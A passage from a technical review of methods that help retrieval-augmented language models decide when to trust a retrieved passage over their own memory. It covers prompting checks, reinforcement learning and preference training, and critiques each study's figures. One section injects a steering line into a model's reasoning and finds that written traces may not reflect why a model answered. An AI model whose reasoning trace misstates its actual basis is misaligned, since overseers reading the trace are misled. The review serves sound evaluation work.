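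When every retrieved passage was unhelpful, Astute RAG was the only retrieval method tested that matched or beat the model's closed-book accuracy. It relies on agreement between passages, which is a weakness on the open web because many pages copy each other and the model's memory may come from one of them.

#### ConflictRAG

ConflictRAG mainly looks for conflicts between retrieved documents. A small classifier compares each pair, and a language model handles the pairs that the classifier labels with low confidence. The system then treats each kind of conflict differently. For conflicting facts, it ranks the sources by qualities such as authority and recency. If the documents come from different times, it prioritizes the latest, and if they express different opinions, it presents all of them.

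ConflictRAG scored 68.9% on ConflictQA, compared with 63.1% for a single prompt asking the model to find and resolve conflicts, 54.1% for a version of Corrective RAG and 49.2% for plain RAG. Part of ConflictRAG's lead may come from how its answers are presented, since removing its notes about conflicts lowered the GPT-4o judge's scores by 2.2–2.5%.

The system also compares the model's closed-book answer with its passage-based one, but it always follows the passage when they disagree, so this check can't prevent over-reliance on the passage. If the conflicts resembled those in Wang and colleagues' Google results, following the passage would be wrong almost half the time.

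### Context-Driven Decomposition

In May 2026, *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* introduced Context-Driven Decomposition, a prompt that makes the model write out a conflict before resolving it. The five steps are:

1. State the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and judge whether it goes against established history or science.
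5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

The passage is already in the prompt at step 2, so it can influence what the model reports as its own knowledge.

The researchers took 2,250 questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify. They made an altered copy of each passage in one of four ways, with about 562 questions for each. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the altered passages:

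| Method | Name swapped | Fact contradicted | Date moved | Distracting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Plain RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Reflection prompt | 69.5% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| Instruction about conflicts | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Decomposition | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

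The reflection prompt imitates Self-RAG without its training, so the table does not show that decomposition beats the trained Self-RAG. The instruction about conflicts, which told the model to use the passage but override it when it contradicted established facts, alone produced 10.5 points of decomposition's 15.1-point gain over plain RAG. The rest of the gain came almost entirely from swapped names and contradicted facts, where there is a specific claim for step 4 to find.

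Claude models started with higher accuracy and gained less. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.2% for Haiku 4.5, from 76.0% to 80.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 79.4% to 82.0% for Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the altered passages, which may have made them less likely to mislead models from another company.

The content of the steps seems to matter. Without step 4, Gemini's average fell to 65.1%, and without step 3 it fell to 66.0%. Five empty steps, such as restating the question, gave only 40.1%, but part of that drop may come from answers in a format the scorer could not read.

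The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they gave Gemini 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with a passage asserting the misconception. Gemini answered 15.0% correctly with plain RAG and 62.0% with decomposition. The researchers did not report closed-book accuracy for these questions, so it is unclear how many correct memories decomposition preserved.

The main results are hard to interpret as a test of whether a model resists false passages. If the altered passages had contained only wrong answers, accuracy could not have been much higher than the closed-book score of 44.7%, but decomposition reached 78.1%. Many passages must have left the right answer recoverable, as the researchers acknowledge, or their string-matching scorer may have credited hedged answers. Decomposition even scored higher on altered passages than on unaltered ones (67.2%).

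### The cost when the passage is right

The 67.2% is also a large loss, because plain RAG scored 84.9% on the same unaltered passages. A check is worthwhile only if false passages are common enough. If it costs $c$ points of accuracy on true passages and gains $g$ points on false ones, it improves overall accuracy when the share of false passages is above

$$f = \frac{c}{c + g}$$

The next table applies this to decomposition and three of Huang and colleagues' methods, using unweighted averages over their six question sets. Each change is relative to the study's own basic prompt.

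| Method | Model | Change on true passages | Change on false passages | Worthwhile if false passages exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, direct answer | GPT-4o mini | −1.7 | +36.1 | 5% |
| Warning, written reasoning | GPT-4o mini | −6.3 | +41.8 | 13% |
| Threshold on closed-book probability | GPT-4o mini | −12.0 | +42.4 | 22% |
| Decomposition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −17.7 | +15.1 | 54% |

The simple warning looks like the best choice for a system that usually finds good pages. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's average by only another 0.6 points and made the model reject more true passages. Decomposition would reduce accuracy unless more than half the passages were false. The two studies used different models and different kinds of false passage, so their exact thresholds are only roughly comparable. Huang and colleagues' basic prompt also told the model to use the passage,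 which probably made the warning look more effective than it would with a neutral prompt.

Running a check only when a conflict seems likely could reduce the computation it requires. In the decomposition study, Gemini scored each question for conflict, and only the top 30% went through the five steps. Accuracy on altered passages was 68.5%, only one percentage point above what would be expected from choosing 30% at random, so the hard part was identifying which questions needed the check.

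### Does the written check control the answer?

A model might write a sensible comparison of sources and then answer for some other reason. To test this, the decomposition researchers inserted a line into the model's reasoning: "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists". They then had the model answer, and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

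Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a sensitivity of 64.1%. On the three Claude models, the sensitivity was between −3% and 7%.

Nobody has established why only Gemini reacted strongly. The researchers suggest that decomposition may help Claude for reasons unrelated to the written conclusion, such as longer output or how it was trained to handle multi-step prompts. It probably also matters that the inserted line is partly an instruction. Gemini ended up far below its plain-RAG score of 63.0%, so the line did more than cancel the benefit of the check. It probably made Gemini follow passages it would otherwise have doubted, while Claude ignored it.

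Claude also had less accuracy to lose. If the line had only cancelled decomposition's benefit, Sonnet's accuracy would have dropped from 80.6% to 76.0%, a sensitivity of less than 6%. Sonnet and Opus instead became slightly more accurate, so their gains apparently did not depend on the written conclusion. A developer who reads such a trace to learn why a model chose a source could therefore be misled. A fairer test would insert a false statement about the facts without telling the model what to trust.

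### Does a checker share the model's blind spots?

A model that has learned something false may approve the same falsehood when it checks an answer. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how often it approves wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its checker misjudges 10 of the 100 answers. Two wrong answers get through if the checker's mistakes are spread evenly, but ten get through if all the mistakes fall on wrong answers. None of the studies in this section measured this overlap, so the size of the problem is unknown.

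In Zhu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 Pro often repeated false conclusions from documents that it could recognise as misleading when it judged them one at a time. Some failures therefore don't come from an inability to recognise misleading documents, and a second call to the same model, with one document and one question, could catch errors that it misses while writing. Huang and colleagues' warning also improved accuracy without a second model.

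The best evidence for separate checkers comes from Corrective RAG. On PopQA, its small evaluator judged the quality of the search results correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0–64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. But Yan and colleagues had trained the evaluator with PopQA's own labels of which Wikipedia page was relevant, and ChatGPT had no such training. The evaluator's advantage may come more from this training than from being a separate model. In ConflictRAG, by contrast, the language model was more accurate than the small trained classifier at detecting conflicts between documents (95.1% against 89.2%), although the classifier was about 20 times faster.

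A separate checker can also have its own blind spots, such as the evaluator's reliance on names. Using it with a different model removes one shared source of error, but not any errors that both models learned from the same web pages.

*A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (Yu, Heyman and colleagues, October 2026) gives some indirect evidence about using a second model. Before answering, each of seven open models read an added explanation, written sometimes by the model itself, as in the first step of Astute RAG, and sometimes by GPT-5.4 Mini. On medical exam questions, the models' own explanations raised accuracy for five of the seven, by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini's raised it for six, by 2.0 to 9.3 points. A stronger model can add knowledge that the first one lacks, which a self-check can't do.

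Yu and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from consistently pushing answers in the right direction. They kept the size of each change in the model's preference for the right answer but randomised its direction, then compared the results with the real ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's explanations passed in 8 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the models' own explanations in 6, and blank filler text in 4. The test is strict enough that Gemma 4B failed it on the medical questions even though GPT-5.4 Mini's explanations corrected 14.1% of its answers and spoiled only 4.7%. The test also revealed harm that average accuracy hides. The explanations changed 19.1% of one 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a set of law, history and medicine questions, but moved its accuracy by 0.1 points.

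## Can training teach a model when to use a passage?

Training can teach a model to ignore irrelevant passages, and this hardly reduces its performance when the passages are good. Teaching it to reject false passages is harder. Reinforcement learning has given the best results so far, but mostly on the same kind of false passage that the model saw in training.

The general approach, controlled-use training, shows a model examples of when to follow a passage, when to ignore it and when to abstain. It is a form of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

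### Altered facts

The oldest method uses the same name swaps as the 2021 tests. For example, a developer might start with the question "Which river flows through Vienna?" and a passage that correctly names the Danube. The developer replaces "Danube" with "Loire" throughout the passage and trains the model to answer "Loire". The model can't get that answer from memory, so it has to learn to take it from the passage.

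Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, with and without 30,653 examples in which the name that answered the question had been swapped for another. Adding these examples raised accuracy on altered passages from 66.8% to 79.6%, counting the new name as correct, and on ordinary passages from 79.3% to 80.7%. Ordinary training data can instead make a model rely more on memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which this happened when a model was trained on questions it could already answer, presumably because it could get them right without reading the passage.

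Training on altered facts can teach a model to follow the passage but not when to reject it, because the target answer always comes from the passage. In the Vienna example, as in a real retrieval error, the model's remembered answer (the Danube) is right and the passage's answer (the Loire) is wrong, and training rewards the model for repeating the error. That may suit a company that wants answers only from its own documents. But on ClashEval, models rarely kept a wrong remembered answer when the passage was right, so for most other uses this training targets the rarer mistake and probably worsens the more common one, which is repeating a wrong passage.

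In *Faithfulness-QA* (April 2026), Ju, Wang and Zhang released 99,094 examples of this kind. Their software finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a list of 76,953. It started from 174,640 questions and discarded 43% of them, mostly because it could not match the answer to a name, date or number. The data therefore contain almost no questions that need a yes-or-no answer or an explanation.

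Some of the swaps produce strange text. One passage says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. All 200 examples in a quality check passed, but the check tested only whether the swap had worked, not whether the text made sense. It also covered only one of the two source datasets. In an example from the other, the new answer is Sri Lanka but the printed passage still names the Maldives.

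Ju and colleagues leave training a model on the data to future work. Such training would probably make a model follow passages more often. However, Xie and colleagues found that models tend to resist crude swaps and accept coherent falsehoods, so this data would train a model to accept passages it had good reason to reject.

### Mixing different kinds of passage

To learn when not to use a passage, a model needs examples of passages it should not use. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, vary the passage and keep the answer the same. Aharoni and colleagues train the model to give two answers, one from each source. Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, train it to explain which passages help. Here is the Vienna question in each format:

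| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues | the top search result, on the Danube in Vienna | Danube |
| | a low-ranked result, on Vienna's coffee houses | Danube |
| | a random passage, on honeybees | Danube |
| Aharoni and colleagues | the original passage | from the passage: Danube; from memory: Danube |
| | the passage with "Loire" swapped in | from the passage: Loire; from memory: Danube |
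| | a random passage, or none | from the passage: unanswerable; from memory: Danube |
| Wei and colleagues | five search results together | Document 2 places Vienna on the Danube. The others are about coffee houses and mention no river. The answer is the Danube. |

#### Irrelevant passages

Yoran and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 1,000 questions or fewer from each of three datasets, which took a few hours on one graphics processor. These are the average scores:

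| Passages in training | Tested with the top search result | Tested with a random passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 46.0 |
| Top results only | 60.7 | 45.3 |
| Equal mix of top, low-ranked and random | 60.9 | 48.4 |

A model trained and tested without any passages scored 48.7, so the mix removed nearly all the harm from random passages. It did not lower the score with good passages.

Results on new kinds of questions were less clear. The researchers trained a model on two sets of multi-step questions and tested it on two others. On Fermi, a set of estimation puzzles, the trained model beat the untrained one with both good and random passages. On Bamboogle, it scored higher with random passages (43.6 against 39.5) but lower with the top search result (64.7 against 68.0). That lower score may not reflect a real loss, because the untrained model had more worked examples in its prompt and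 Bamboogle has only about 120 questions.

This training has two weaknesses. A passage about honeybees doesn't contradict the answer to a question about the Danube, so the model learns to judge whether a passage is relevant, which doesn't help when a relevant passage is false. The model may also learn to guess, because it is always trained to give an answer, even when neither the passage nor its memory contains one. Yoran and colleagues dropped the single-step questions that a version of GPT-3 could not answer, but the much smaller Llama may not have known the answers to all the rest.

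#### One answer from each source

The two-answer model shows the user when its two answers conflict and lets them choose. Its answers from the passage were right for 84.9% of altered passages and 78.1% of ordinary ones. Accuracy was 18 points higher on altered passages than with ordinary training, and about one point lower on ordinary passages. The model also marked random passages as unanswerable 99.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% when its training included no altered facts.

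The model's answers from memory are much less useful. Without a passage, it answered 31.1% of questions correctly, but only 7.4% of those whose answers had not appeared as answers in the training data. Most of its correct answers from memory were therefore probably ones it had just seen in training.

The memory answer also depends on the passage. With ordinary passages it was right 74.9% of the time, far above 31.1%, so the model must often have copied it from the passage. Agreement between the two answers is therefore not independent confirmation. But with altered passages, the two answers matched only 18.5% of the time. A model that copies from ordinary passages but not from altered ones has probably learned to recognise altered text. Aharoni and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why passage answers were more accurate on altered passages than on ordinary ones. A well-written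 false article might not contain the same clues.

#### Explaining which passages help

Wei and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write its own training data. The model received a question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and explained how the documents led to that answer. The researchers then trained it to produce the explanation without being given the answer. Unlike Self-RAG's training, this requires no labels from a stronger model.

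On Natural Questions, this method scored 65.7%, compared with 56.6% for training on the answers alone. But the scorer accepted any response that contained the right answer, which favors long responses. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the lead shrank from 9.1 points to 4.6 (69.7% against 65.1%). With the same judge, an untrained model given a few of the explanations in its prompt scored 67.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model write an explanation, and a developer can get much of it without training.

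The skill carried over to other kinds of questions, and possibly to programming. After training only on PopQA, the model solved 64.6% of the HumanEval coding problems with retrieved documents, up from 59.8%, but the gain is about eight problems. These scores combine questions with good and bad search results, so they don't show whether the model became better at rejecting false passages or worse at using true ones.

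### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to specify which source the model should use. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes the better answers more likely. SPARK, covered earlier, trained its gates this way. A common version called GRPO compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the other answers in its group:

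$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is a problem when a false passage is convincing. If the model writes "Loire" every time it reads the altered passage, there are no "Danube" answers to reward.

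*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which supplies the missing answers:

1. The model answers the question several times with the passage and several times without it.
2. Each answer earns a reward if it matches the correct answer, whichever source it came from.
3. The method puts all the answers in one group and calculates their advantages.
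4. Training makes the better answers more likely when the passage is in the prompt, including those the model wrote without it.

Suppose the model writes "Loire" all four times with the altered passage, and writes "Danube" three times and "Rhine" once without it. Three of the eight answers are right, so each "Danube" answer has an advantage of about 1.29 and each of the others has about −0.77. The model learns to answer "Danube" despite the passage. If the passage had been right and the memory wrong, the same calculation would have given the positive advantage to answers that matched the passage.

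Passages are usually more accurate than memory, so this training could gradually stop the model from using its memory at all. To prevent that, the method multiplies the negative advantages of remembered answers by a number between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. In one run this multiplier reached 0.01 within eight steps, so training barely penalized wrong answers from memory. The reward also doesn't encourage abstention, since a refusal doesn't match the correct answer either.

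#### Results on right and wrong passages

The main test used ConFiQA, which pairs some questions with true passages and others with altered ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over ConFiQA's three parts. "Wrong" means the passage was false and the model had to give the true answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, right passage | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong passage | Llama 3.1 8B, right passage | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong passage |
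|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| Training on correct answers | 74.8% | 22.6% | 75.3% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy does not degrade when passages are fully accurate. This is true compared with the untrained model, but plain GRPO did better than Knowledgeable-R1 on four of the six sets of right passages. By the break-even formula from the previous section, Knowledgeable-R1 is a better choice than GRPO for Qwen if more than about 8% of passages are false, and for Llama if more than about 21% are false.

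Training greatly reduced Qwen's over-reliance on passages. On questions Qwen had answered correctly without a passage, its accuracy when given a false one was 26.9% before training, 55.5% after GRPO and 78.4% after Knowledgeable-R1. When the passage was right and Qwen's own answer was wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 scored three points below GRPO on one part of ConFiQA and one point above it on another.

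A developer can also adjust the balance. When the researchers doubled the weight on answers written with the passage, Qwen scored 78.0% with right passages and 32.7% with wrong ones on one part of ConFiQA, compared with 77.4% and 19.7% with GRPO. So a model can get better at rejecting false passages without getting worse at using true ones, at least when the test passages resemble the training passages.

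#### Does it learn to recognise false passages?

Half the passages in the main training runs were false. The researchers also tried smaller shares with Qwen on ConFiQA's multi-step questions:

| False passages in training | GRPO, right / wrong passage | Knowledgeable-R1, right / wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6% / 14.3% | 72.1% / 17.3% |
| 25% | 74.9% / 20.0% | 73.8% / 29.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% / 26.9% | 75.1% / 43.9% |

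The paper argues that the gain at 1% shows that the model learned to recognise unreliable passages, rather than just to expect false passages often. A three-point gain is weak evidence. The high accuracy on correct passages in the last row is better evidence, because a model that had learned to discount all passages would have lost accuracy there. A developer could therefore train on many false passages even if the real search engine rarely returns one.

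The model may still be recognising something specific to ConFiQA. On the multi-step questions, the trained model scored 36.7% with no passage but 43.9% with a false one. A false passage shouldn't raise the score, so the passages probably contained clues to the true answer, or the model learned how the dataset alters them. Neither would help the model reject a convincing false article on the open web.

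Knowledgeable-R1 generalized fairly well to new questions. When the two models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on two other sets of multi-step questions, it beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons, by up to 4.2 points, and lost the fourth by 1.9. But the passages in these tests mixed useful text with distractors, so the comparisons don't test whether the model can reject new kinds of falsehood.

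### Making the conflict visible

A model trained with Knowledgeable-R1 gives no direct sign of which source it used. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, try to make the choice visible with a method called TCR. It calculates three scores before the model answers:

- how closely the passage matches the question's topic
- how factually consistent the passage is with the question
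- how likely the model is to know the answer itself, which they call self-answerability

Small trained networks turn these scores into vectors that the model reads before the prompt, as if they were extra words. The model stays frozen, and the additions amount to 0.3% of its parameters. A developer can inspect the scores behind any answer. When self-answerability was below 0.3, the model replaced its remembered answer with the passage's about 42% of the time, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting the model's memory when self-answerability is above 0.7. That rule would fail for facts that have changed since training, because the model can still be confident in an outdated answer.

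It is also unclear how the consistency score detects a conflict with memory, since it compares the passage with the question. For the question "Which river flows through Vienna?", a passage that names the Danube and one that names the Loire are equally consistent with the question.

The paper's results on misleading passages contradict each other. Its abstract states that TCR cut the rate at which such passages override the model by 29.3 points. The results table marks this measure as "lower is better", yet Llama 3 8B's score rises from 19.5 with a plain prompt to 61.9 with TCR. The label is probably reversed, because elsewhere the paper treats a fall in this score as damage. But even with the label corrected, the changes in the table range from 37 to 43 points, which doesn't match the abstract's 29.3.

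The other results are more consistent. Llama's score for using the passage to fill gaps in its knowledge rose from 42.4 to 69.2, so TCR doesn't seem to make it ignore good passages. On subjects outside its training, F1 rose from 46.7 to 55.8 for biomedical questions and from 44.1 to 52.7 for financial ones.

### Training on reasoning about sources

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, train models to reason about documents that disagree with each other. Each training example contains a written trace with three stages:

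1. Label each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting it or irrelevant, and note its key fact.
2. Classify the documents as having no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation.
3. Write an answer with citations, or refuse because the evidence is insufficient.

They trained four models on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others. Training most improved the models' choices about when to refuse. Refusal F1 combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of necessary refusals that the model made. It was at most 0.43 for the untrained models and at least 0.83 for the trained ones, with prompts ranging from 40 to 1,965 words.

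Training did not consistently make the models better at finding the right answer. The share of responses that gave the right answer rose in seven of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce. With the longest prompt it rose for all four models, but with the shortest it fell for three of them (from 70.0% to 62.7% for Mistral 7B). The untrained models almost never refused with the shortest prompt, so some of that drop probably came from the models becoming more cautious after training.

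The trace seems to help. With the short prompt, two models trained on the same examples without it did worse on every measure, although the versions with traces also had 3–6% more data. The traces made outputs about ten times longer, which adds cost and delay. They also address only conflicts between documents. If every document repeats the same falsehood, a model can complete all three stages correctly and still give a false answer.

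The models may also have learned to recognise where an example came from. All 128 test questions that called for a refusal came from one existing dataset, which also supplied refusals for training, while the answerable questions came from elsewhere. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the passages that contained an answer and those that didn't came from different datasets, the models tended to answer or abstain according to the dataset. Training on both kinds of passage for the same question worked better in most cases. But this pairing doesn't remove every clue. The altered passages in *DisentQA* were copies of ordinary ones in the same training set, and the model still seems to have learned to tell them apart.

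## Can preference training balance the passage against memory?

Preference training can make a model rely on retrieved passages more or less, depending on the training examples. Some evidence suggests it can teach a model both to use good passages and to ignore irrelevant ones, but there is very little evidence that it helps a model reject false ones. Most of the methods date from 2024 and used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

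### Pairs of answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input, with one marked as better. Supervised training shows a model only what to write, while a pair also shows it what to avoid. For the question about Vienna's river, a developer could build two kinds of pair:

| Passage | Model's memory | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loire (wrong) | Danube (right) | Danube | Loire, copied from the passage |
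| Danube (right) | Rhine (wrong) | Danube | Rhine, recalled from memory |

The training pairs need to include some where the passage is wrong and some where the model's memory is wrong. With only the first kind, the model would learn to distrust passages in general, and with only the second, it would learn to copy whatever passage it is given.

Most of the methods below train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, DPO reduces this loss:

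$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p_0(a \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(b \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the input, here the question and the passage.
- $a$ is the better answer and $b$ the worse one.
- $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer.
- $p_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before this training began.
- $\sigma$ is the function used earlier that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
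- $m$ is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the margin.

The two copies are identical at the start of training, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 10 lowers the loss to $-\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.31$. At that margin, training has multiplied the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by about 22,000.

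The DPO loss measures change from the starting model, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model gives the better answer. Suppose a false passage initially makes "Loire" 900 times as likely as "Danube". A margin of 5 cuts that ratio by a factor of about 148 and lowers the loss to 0.47, but "Loire" is still six times as likely. *RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) gives a formal version of this argument, which shows that DPO can fail on passages that strongly influence the model's answer, but not how often it does.

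### Training the model to follow the passage

For *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs in which the preferred answer always follows the passage. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a description containing each fact, and replaced the key names. One question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore held citizenship. In the altered text, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States, so the preferred answer is Komšić and the rejected one is Charles III.

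The researchers tested the trained models on ConFiQA, the dataset they built this way, which has three parts with 6,000 examples each. The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer in the part with one altered fact per question.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised training on the preferred answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
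| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

These are large changes, though the "35% to 280%" in the paper's abstract refers to relative increases, averaged over the three parts. The effect carried over to Natural Questions with swapped names, where the share of responses containing the passage's answer rose from 51–61% to 89–98%, although that score also includes responses that mention both answers.

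Supervised training on the same preferred answers made almost no difference. Bi and colleagues conclude that training must contrast the preferred answer with a rejected one. But their supervised baseline may have been weak, since Aharoni and colleagues gained 13 points from supervised training on altered facts.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the goal. Knowledgeable-R1, the reinforcement learning method in the previous section, used the same ConFiQA data to teach the opposite behavior. It would reward the answer "Charles III", while Context-DPO trains the model to prefer "Komšić". Like other training on altered facts, Context-DPO would probably increase over-reliance in a system that searches the open web. The main results include no test in which the model should reject the passage.

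The same disagreement affects how to interpret untrained models' scores. GPT-4o gave ConFiQA's altered answer only 12.1% of the time, and Bi and colleagues take this as a sign that more advanced models are less faithful to their context. By ClashEval's standard, the low score would be good. GPT-4o adopted false answers much more often on ClashEval (60.8%), probably in part because ConFiQA asks about very well-known subjects and doesn't count responses that also mention the true answer.

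Developers can also build pairs that favor the passage without altering any facts. In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025), the preferred sentences come from a dataset's reference answers, and the model writes the rejected ones without seeing the passages. A sentence written from memory can still be right, so the researchers try to keep only the rejected sentences that are less faithful than the reference. In later rounds, the model scores its own sentences to make new pairs.

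### Learning from answers that retrieval spoiled

*RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite problem in LLaVA-Med-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images. The system retrieves reports written for similar images and adds them to the prompt, but a report on a similar X-ray can easily be wrong for this patient. Of the model's wrong answers with retrieval, 47–59% were to questions it had answered correctly without the reports.

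RULE turns these cases into training pairs in which the correct answer is preferred and the wrong answer the model gave after reading the reports is rejected. It leaves out cases where a report corrected the model, so every pair trains the model to rely less on the retrieved text.

#### Choosing how many reports to retrieve

RULE also chooses how many reports ($k$) to put in the prompt. Too few may omit what the model needs, and too many may add misleading text. The procedure has four steps:

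1. The developer sets a limit on the error rate, $\alpha$, and a small tolerance, $\delta$.
2. For each candidate $k$, the system answers a set of validation questions, and the developer records the error rate.
3. A statistical test gives a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were above the limit.
4. The developer accepts $k$ if its p-value is no greater than $\delta$ divided by the number of candidates.

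This gives the guarantee

$$\Pr\big[\text{error rate}(k) \le \alpha \text{ for every accepted } k\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

For example, with 500 validation questions, ten candidate values of $k$, a limit of 20% and a tolerance of 5%, a value of $k$ with 14% errors would pass, but one with 17% would not, because a true error rate of 20% is too likely to produce 17% by chance. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the validation questions. It also covers only the average error rate, so it can't identify which reports are misleading.

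#### Results

The researchers tested RULE on yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 wrote from real medical reports in three datasets. IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, and Harvard-FairVLMed contains eye images.

| Version of LLaVA-Med-1.5 | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Retrieval | 77.2% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| Retrieval, calibrated $k$ | 78.6% | 80.6% | 76.5% |
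| Retrieval, preference training | 84.1% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| Retrieval, both | 87.8% | 87.1% | 83.9% |

On these questions, the full system was about 15 points more accurate on average than the model without retrieval. (The 47.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative figure that also includes scores for writing reports.)

The trained model probably still uses the reports, even though the pairs all push it away from them, because calibrating the number of reports still raised its accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Accuracy on cases where the report is right and the model's own answer is wrong would show any harm from the training more clearly, but the main results don't separate those cases.

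The training may also have improved the model's ability to read medical images, since every pair includes a correct answer about one. Testing the trained model without any reports would help show how much of the gain came from better image reading.

### Combining both kinds of pair

A few months later, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MMed-RAG*, added pairs for the cases RULE leaves out. They trained the same model on three kinds of pair:

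- Where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, the rejected answer is the one the model gave without the reports.
- Where retrieval spoiled a right answer, the rejected answer is the one it gave with them.
- For image pairs, the preferred answer uses the patient's image, while the rejected answer comes from a noisy, unrelated image with the original patient's retrieved reports. The rejected answer matches the correct one, but the model can only have got it from the reports.

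The image pairs address the model's tendency to copy the reports instead of using the image, which accuracy alone would not reveal. When the model had answered wrongly from an unrelated image, adding the original image's reports made its answer correct in 55.1% of cases, evidently because it copied them. With the full system, this rate fell to 28.2%.

The over-reliance rate fell from 43.3% to 8.4%, the largest drop reported by any study in this section. This result is hard to compare with others because the paper defines the rate in two ways, as the share of correct answers that retrieval made wrong and as a share of all errors. The full system also had a better retriever and a filter for weak matches, so preference training alone doesn't explain the drop.

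Xia and colleagues also trained versions of the model on one kind of pair at a time. These scores average accuracy and two related measures:

| Pairs used in training | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.0 | 66.6 |
| Image pairs | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| Retrieval corrected the answer | 80.3 | 79.4 |
| Retrieval spoiled the answer | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| All three, in the full system | 85.8 | 87.2 |

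Training on pairs that favor the reports and training on pairs that oppose them gave scores within a point of each other. Much of the gain may therefore come from something both kinds of pair share, such as practice at answering medical questions correctly, rather than from their direction. The retriever and filter alone also raised the scores to 79.6 and 75.7, and it is unclear whether the versions trained on one kind of pair included the retriever and filter.

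#### KnowPO

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, used written questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, with four documents for each. The model should follow a document that contains an answer, and otherwise answer from memory. One of their examples asks who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election, which the model remembers as Joe Biden:

| Documents | Better answer | Worse answer | Error that the pair discourages |
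|---|---|---|---|
| Report that Biden withdrew and Kamala Harris became the presumed nominee | Harris | Biden | ignoring the passage |
| The same | Harris | Mark Kelly, named as a possible running mate | taking the wrong name from the passage |
| Describe the 1968 election | Biden | Hubert Humphrey | using an irrelevant passage |

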